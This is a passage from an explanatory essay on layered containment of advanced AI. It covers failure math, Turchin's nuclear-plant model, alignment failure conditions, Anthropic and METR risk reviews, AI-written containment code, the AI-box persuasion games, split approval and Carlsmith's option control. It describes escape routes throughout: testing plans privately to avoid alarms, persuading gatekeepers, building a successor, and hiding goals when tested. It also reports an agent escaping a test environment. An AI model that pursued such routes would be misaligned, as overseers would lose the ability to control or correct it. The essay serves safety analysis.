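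Extra layers still help against a system like this. If it can think of N plans, the expected number that get past every layer is

N × pⁿ,

so each new layer that misses one plan in ten forces the system to think of ten times as many. With eight such layers and 10,000 plans, there is only about a one in 10,000 chance that a successful plan exists. However, a superintelligence might come up with ten times as many plans fairly easily, and nobody knows how many it could produce.

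If one layer misses no plans, the expected number that get past every layer is zero, however many plans the system has. A thermal fuse comes close to this for overheating, and a gate with a formal proof comes close for the actions its policy covers. For the harm it prevents, one such layer is worth more than many fallible ones. It does nothing about other harms, so the fuse would not stop the system from changing its evaluator.

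#### How detection limits the number of attempts

Alarms make it less likely that a persistent system will succeed in the end. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads the staff to shut the system down for good. If the system keeps trying until it either succeeds or loses the chance, it will succeed with probability

s / (s + d(1 − s)).

If s is one in 100 and the staff never notice a failure, the system is certain to succeed eventually. If they notice one failure in ten, its chance falls to 9%, and if they notice half, to 2%. Even unreliable detection can therefore make up for weak barriers if the staff act on the alarm.

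The formula assumes that the system has to try a plan to find out whether it works. With an accurate self-model, it could test many plans in its own reasoning, where a failure sets off no alarm, and attempt only the most promising one. The staff can counter this by making success depend on things the system cannot learn from the design, such as a random draw that has not happened yet. The system would then have to attempt a plan in the real world to find out whether it works, and the staff might notice the attempt.

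### The nuclear plant as a model

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) applies the safety engineering of nuclear power plants to AI. Bostrom uses "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative begins to act against its owners. In a nuclear plant, operators and control rods manage normal running, and the reactor's physics makes a runaway reaction difficult. If something still goes wrong, emergency rods shut the reactor down, backup systems cool it, and a concrete building and an exclusion zone limit the damage.

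Turchin's containment has four levels. The first is a design that should make the AI fail safely. The second uses monitoring and limits on the AI's abilities to catch a treacherous turn and prevent self-improvement. The third is meant to isolate the AI from the outside world, and the fourth to stop it if it gets out. Turchin collects more than 50 ideas, none of them reliable enough to use alone.

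The layers of a nuclear plant are fairly independent because they act at different stages of an accident and work in different ways. Chernobyl lacked several of these layers, but even a well-equipped plant can have a common-cause failure. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

A reactor also doesn't look for gaps in its own defences. Turchin acknowledges that multiplying the layers' failure rates may be misleading, because an agent good enough at achieving its goals may get through every layer.

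Turchin is more hopeful about AI of roughly human level, partly because it would struggle to improve itself in secret. The most effective methods involve running a test copy or restarting the system, which staff could see in the pattern of computation. Turchin estimates that an AI would more than double its computation by building a model of itself. That increase would be a useful signal, but only of some kinds of self-knowledge. A system could learn its architecture from manuals without running a second copy, though it might need one to test a change.

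Turchin also suggests that designers add random noise to the AI's internal workings, so that some of its reasoning goes wrong. This might work better if the AI knew about it, because it would then expect any long and complicated escape plan to fail, and might not think one worth trying. The noise would also make its ordinary work worse. That is tolerable for tasks such as proving theorems, where a separate program can check the results, but less so for running furnaces.

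Turchin concludes that many independent measures could give a relatively high chance of containing a human-level AI, but might not hold a superintelligent one. The measures should therefore be used to stop an AI from becoming superintelligent. Since Turchin expects any containment to fail eventually, people should also use a powerful AI as seldom as possible. If each use carries a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, 1,000 uses carry a risk of about 10%. For example, an owner could ask the AI to write a narrow program that searches for new drugs, then run that program as often as necessary.

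Turchin is judging the measures as a whole and does not derive this verdict from measured failure rates. The verdict also concerns a somewhat different proposal, which is mostly meant to keep an AI below a dangerous level of ability. But the advice about limited use applies at any level of ability. The laboratory's staff could ask the system for a plan of experiments once a month and carry it out with ordinary software, which would give the system far fewer opportunities to act than letting it run the furnaces all day.

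### Which layers fail together?

To estimate β, designers need to know which conditions would defeat several layers at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such conditions across seven methods of giving AI suitable goals. They listed seven general conditions in which a method might fail and judged which ones affect each method.

Three of the methods suit the way companies already train their models: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI. According to Dung and Mai, learning from human feedback may fail in five of the seven conditions:

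- The AI's abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
- The AI learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training on something like insecure code makes it misbehave much more broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The good behaviour it learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

The other two methods may also fail in all five of these conditions, and when AIs collude with one another. A company that used all three methods could therefore still have no protection in any of the five.

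AI debate and representation engineering do much better as a pair. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust the activations that stand for concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai consider debate vulnerable to most of the conditions and representation engineering to only two. The only condition that clearly threatens both is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. But nobody has shown that the two methods work well together in a leading model.

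Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base their ratings on argument rather than measurement. The three methods that are easiest to combine all add feedback to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. This makes them easy to combine, but it may also give them the same weaknesses. Containment could have a similar problem if designers chose barriers that fit easily into the same software.

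The laboratory's staff could draw up a table of the same kind for their own safeguards:

| Condition | Hidden tests | Signed approvals | Thermal fuse | No network card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns the full design | May fail | Hold | Holds | Holds |
| Someone finds a shortcut in the signature mathematics | Hold | Fail | Holds | Holds |
| The computer's chips have a hidden flaw | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
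| One careless technician maintains everything | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The problems in the first two rows each defeat one safeguard. The chip flaw threatens three, so the staff might run the tests and check the signatures on machines from different manufacturers. The problem in the last row threatens all four, and better hardware would not solve it. The staff would have to give different people responsibility for different safeguards, but those people could still make the same mistakes or give in to the same persuasion.

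A table like this can include only the conditions that people think of. A superintelligence might find a common cause that is missing from it, so the staff should treat any estimate of β as a minimum.

### A review of layers in use

AI companies already combine several kinds of evidence and protection to defend the safety of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment (goals at odds with the developers' intentions) that was both unknown and present in every situation. It also argued that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that was known or appeared only in certain situations, but were only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that was unknown and present in every situation. The safeguards were therefore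 least reliable against the kind of system that containment is supposed to hold.

One limitation Anthropic listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knew when it was being tested could hide both its abilities and its goals, so this one problem would make the evidence on both less reliable.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available in July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would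 detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' judgement is a best guess made with limited access, but it is one of the few independent assessments of how much such layers add in practice.

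A superintelligence would not have the limits that reassured them, and those limits may already be weakening. In November, after getting much fuller access to Anthropic's data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If limited ability was the layer that contributed most to safety in 2026, developers will need other barriers to replace it.

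## Could the system reach its ends without altering itself?

One objection to layered containment is that self-modification is only one way for the system to reach its goals. Suppose the laboratory system aimed to keep the staff from ever replacing it. It could build another AI to do the work, or persuade people to help, without changing its own code, weights or permissions. It might also become so useful that its owners chose to remove the gates.

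### Building a successor

The gates on self-modification check changes to existing parts. If the system designed a new AI and somebody ran it on a computer outside the laboratory, the six modules would stay the same, so their gates would not block it. The new AI would not appear in the laboratory's access matrix, and it might be more capable than the original and have no gates of its own.

The best reply is that building a new AI is also an action that containment can restrict. A new AI needs computing power, storage and usually training data. If every outside effect has to pass the gatekeeper, as Moon and Varshney's proof requires, the staff can refuse requests for these resources. Under take-grant rules, a successor that the system built inside its own boundary would gain no new permissions. The system may also hesitate to build a successor because, as Salib argues, it cannot be sure the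 successor would share its goals.

This reply is much weaker when people want the successor. A company that owns a very capable AI will probably ask it to help design the next one, and will then supply the computers and data itself.

#### How much of AI development does AI already do?

In a 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed to the company's codebase in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. However, the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since one good idea can matter more than thousands of lines.

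Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, also looks at research. The company grouped about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's part in it from no involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, and none of the work reached full autonomy.

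OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that it rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

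Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own model as the judge. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Still, the direction is clear, and the successor route doesn't require an escape. McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that organisations give control to AI one delegation at a time, rather than AI taking it from people.

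#### What if the system writes its own containment?

An AI that writes most of a company's code may also write the code that restricts it. If the laboratory's staff asked the system for a new version of the gatekeeper, the trusted core would include code written by the AI it is meant to restrain.

They could review what it wrote, but reviewing takes time. If a team once had just enough time to check all its code and now produces 45 times as much, it can check only about 2% in the same hours. IT之家 also reports Anthropic's oversight figures, which suggest that people can already review only a small fraction of its agents' work. In August the agents made over a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Another system examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to a human reviewer.

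Reading the code may not be enough either. The computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that clean source code proves little if the compiler, the tool that translates it into machine instructions, is untrustworthy. A partial remedy is to build the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and check that the result is the same.

The staff don't have to review everything equally, though. The enforcer that installs signed changes can be small enough for people to write by hand. For the rest, they can require machine-checked proofs, so it matters much less whether the system wrote the code. They should not let the system write both the gatekeeper and the specification for it.

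McKee suggests that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If the system can design a new planner every week but the laboratory takes a month to check one, the staff have to reject three out of four designs unread or approve designs they haven't checked.

### Influence through permitted outputs

A useful system has to affect people. If the laboratory's staff would do the same thing whatever the planner told them, they could switch it off and lose nothing. Therefore, no gate can completely block the planner's advice without making the system useless. Even accurate advice can steer people through what it includes and what it puts first.

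The staff can narrow this channel. For example, they could let the system do nothing except rank ten experiments they have already approved. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings, so each answer carries about 22 bits of information, which is less than three typed characters and too little to hold an argument. But the system could then never propose a new experiment, which may be the reason they built it.

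#### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky used role-play to test whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. He played the AI, and a volunteer who was sure they could refuse played the gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win just by saying no until time ran out, and Yudkowsky could not offer real money or make real threats.

Yudkowsky won the first two games. He then played three more for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. The players kept the conversations secret.

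The games showed that people can be certain they will refuse and then give way, but not how often this would happen. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins out of five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were volunteers already interested in the question, and they knew no real AI would get out. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would have worked on an engineer with a written policy to follow. On the other hand, a superintelligence would presumably argue better than a person pretending to be one.

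#### What controlled studies find

Researchers have since measured how well AI persuades people, usually by testing whether it changes their opinions. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

In 2025 Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater about 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts it did no better than a human. Hackenburg and colleagues found much less benefit from personal details in a far larger study that year, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions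 made them up to 27% more persuasive, but both methods also made them less accurate.

In another 2025 experiment, by Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz while a persuader tried to steer their answers. This comes closer to the gatekeeper's position because some of the persuaders were trying to mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more answers than human persuaders who earned a bonus for success, whether it was steering people towards the right answer or the wrong one.

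None of these participants had a duty to resist persuasion, and shifting an opinion or a quiz answer is far easier than getting someone to approve a change that a written policy forbids. But the models in these studies are well behind today's, and the results give no reason to think AI persuasion stops at the human level.

#### Splitting the approval

One person with sole power to open the gate was part of what made the AI-box games winnable. Banks and armed forces avoid this by requiring several people to agree. Suppose the system could talk any one member of the laboratory's staff into approving a harmful change 10% of the time, and each member would correctly approve a good change 95% of the time. If they decide independently, the results are:

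| Rule | Harmful change gets through | Good change gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 95% |
| Both of two must agree | 1% | 90% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring approval from three of five people does better than relying on one person on both counts. The staff would also have to keep their decisions independent, because five people who read the same brilliant argument may all be fooled by it. They could give some approvers only a colleague's plain description of the change, and forbid private conversations between the system and any approver.

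McKee adds that someone controls a system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and if they have something to lose by failing to act. A committee whose members can each blame the others would not meet the last condition, so McKee wants a named person accountable for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents follow without asking again.

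Splitting approval among five people protects against pressure on individuals, but much less against a plan that nobody can understand. If none of the five can recognize the harm in a proposed experiment, they will probably all approve it.

### Pressure to loosen the gates

The staff may also open the gates without any persuasion from the system, because restrictions cost money. Suppose the gates reduce the laboratory's output by a fifth and prevent a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that would cost society 100 years of that output. They save society an average of one year's output every year, far more than they cost. But if the owner would go bankrupt after losing ten years' output, its own expected loss is only a tenth of a year's output each year. That is less than the gates cost, so the owner gains by removing them. Competition makes this worse, because a rival without gates can take the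 laboratory's customers.

The documented cases of such pressure concern companies' safeguards in general, not the containment of a superintelligence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Some of its testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's measurements and a trial with users looked good, so the company went ahead. It withdrew the update within days. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

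Companies have also accepted competitive disadvantages. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost" and that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. McKee notes that, in the same month, the leaders of the largest AI companies publicly said capabilities were improving too fast and none of them could slow down alone.

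Anthropic tells investors something similar in its stock market filing, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company. Under such a plan, every gate on AI research is a cost to the business.

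No AI caused the pressure in any of these cases. A contained system could add to it just by doing excellent work and claiming that it could do much more with fewer restrictions, which might be true.

The laboratory could take the decision away from the people under pressure by treating any weakening of a gate as a change to the trusted core, requiring several signatures, a month's delay and the agreement of someone outside the company whose pay doesn't depend on the results. This would stop a hasty decision, but not owners who want fewer restrictions year after year, because they can eventually replace the people who sign. Only a rule that also binds their rivals removes the commercial reason for loosening the gates.

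### Option control

*Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, offers a way to think about all these routes together. Carlsmith calls an attempt to act against human control "going rogue". An AI goes rogue if its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Motivation control tries to change what the AI wants, whereas option control changes what it can do or what it gets in return.

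To put this in numbers, let p be the chance that the AI's best rogue plan succeeds, and let S, F and C be how much it values success, failure and cooperation. It goes rogue if

pS + (1 − p)F > C.

If the AI values breaking containment at 100, failing at 0 and cooperating at 20, it will try to break containment once its chance of success passes 20%. Better gates lower that chance. The staff can also make cooperation more valuable to the AI, for example by giving it some safe resources to use as it likes in return. If the value of cooperation rises to 50, the AI will not try unless its chance of success exceeds 50%. Gates that stop only self-modification may leave that chance unchanged, because the AI can switch to its next-best plan.

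Carlsmith sees superhuman strategies as the central difficulty. A superintelligence may form plans that people could not foresee and block, or recognise and interrupt once they are under way. Careful checking may also take too many resources to apply to every action, or be too slow to stop a harmful one.

Restricting the AI's abilities won't solve the central problem, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly everything. Restricting its environment could work in principle, but Carlsmith expects that anticipating or detecting superhuman plans will take superhuman thinking from an AI that people can trust. People might get this kind of thinking by combining weaker or narrower AIs whose work they can check. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dicey" if they have to rely on AIs that might collude with the one they are guarding.

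Testing has the same problem, because the test team would need abilities similar to the system's. Even if such a team found no weakness, the system might still think of something the team missed.

#### Could only another superintelligence stop one?

Carlsmith also considers a stronger hypothesis, that only another superintelligent agent can keep a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. If this is right, the AIs guarding the system would have to be superintelligent too, and they could take over if they coordinated with the contained system. Adding more guards would not help if they could all join in. Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true.

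The hypothesis that containment needs a superintelligent guard is false for some particular harms. A thermal fuse cuts off a furnace and a proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and neither needs any intelligence. The hypothesis is most convincing for harms that nobody can specify beforehand, such as a series of harmless-looking recommendations that gradually makes the laboratory dependent on its system. Whether containment needs such a guard therefore depends on how much of the danger designers can turn into fixed conditions on actions. They can do that for a successor that needs ten thousand processors, but probably not for advice.

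Carlsmith thinks option control can be useful without being perfect. The goals of an AI with one unlikely route to power don't need to be as trustworthy as those of an AI with many easy routes. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems that are not yet superintelligent, which could help develop better safeguards. He thinks people will probably also need a mature science of giving AI the right motives by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence.

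### Alignment first, or a limit on capability

Some people would therefore put alignment first and use containment as a supplement. A system with good goals might see every route described here, and others its designers never imagined, and take none of them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that no one should deploy a superintelligence without being able to robustly align and control it. But it is hard to know whether alignment has worked, because a system with bad goals could behave well for as long as that suited it. Containment can limit the damage while people find out, and alignment can prevent harms that no gate was designed to catch.

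The other approach is to avoid building a system that the safeguards can't hold. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a version of this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

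They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so the agreed limit would be a minimum perplexity for all models.

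Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). He acknowledges that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare, are a weak guide to what a model can do in practice, and leave out improvements made after the first stage of training. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could keep its score high without making its model much less capable. They would still welcome a limit as one of several measures, though they think other ways of slowing development would work better.

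Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where to set it, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, the agreement would face the same commercial pressure as a single laboratory's gates. If the agreement held, it would ease that pressure, because no company could gain customers by exceeding the limit.

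A limit would also give safety work more time, and people disagree about how much it needs. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says safety depends on progress in safety methods, accurate estimates of risk, and the ability to hold back development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it is possible to build AI safely and considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China.
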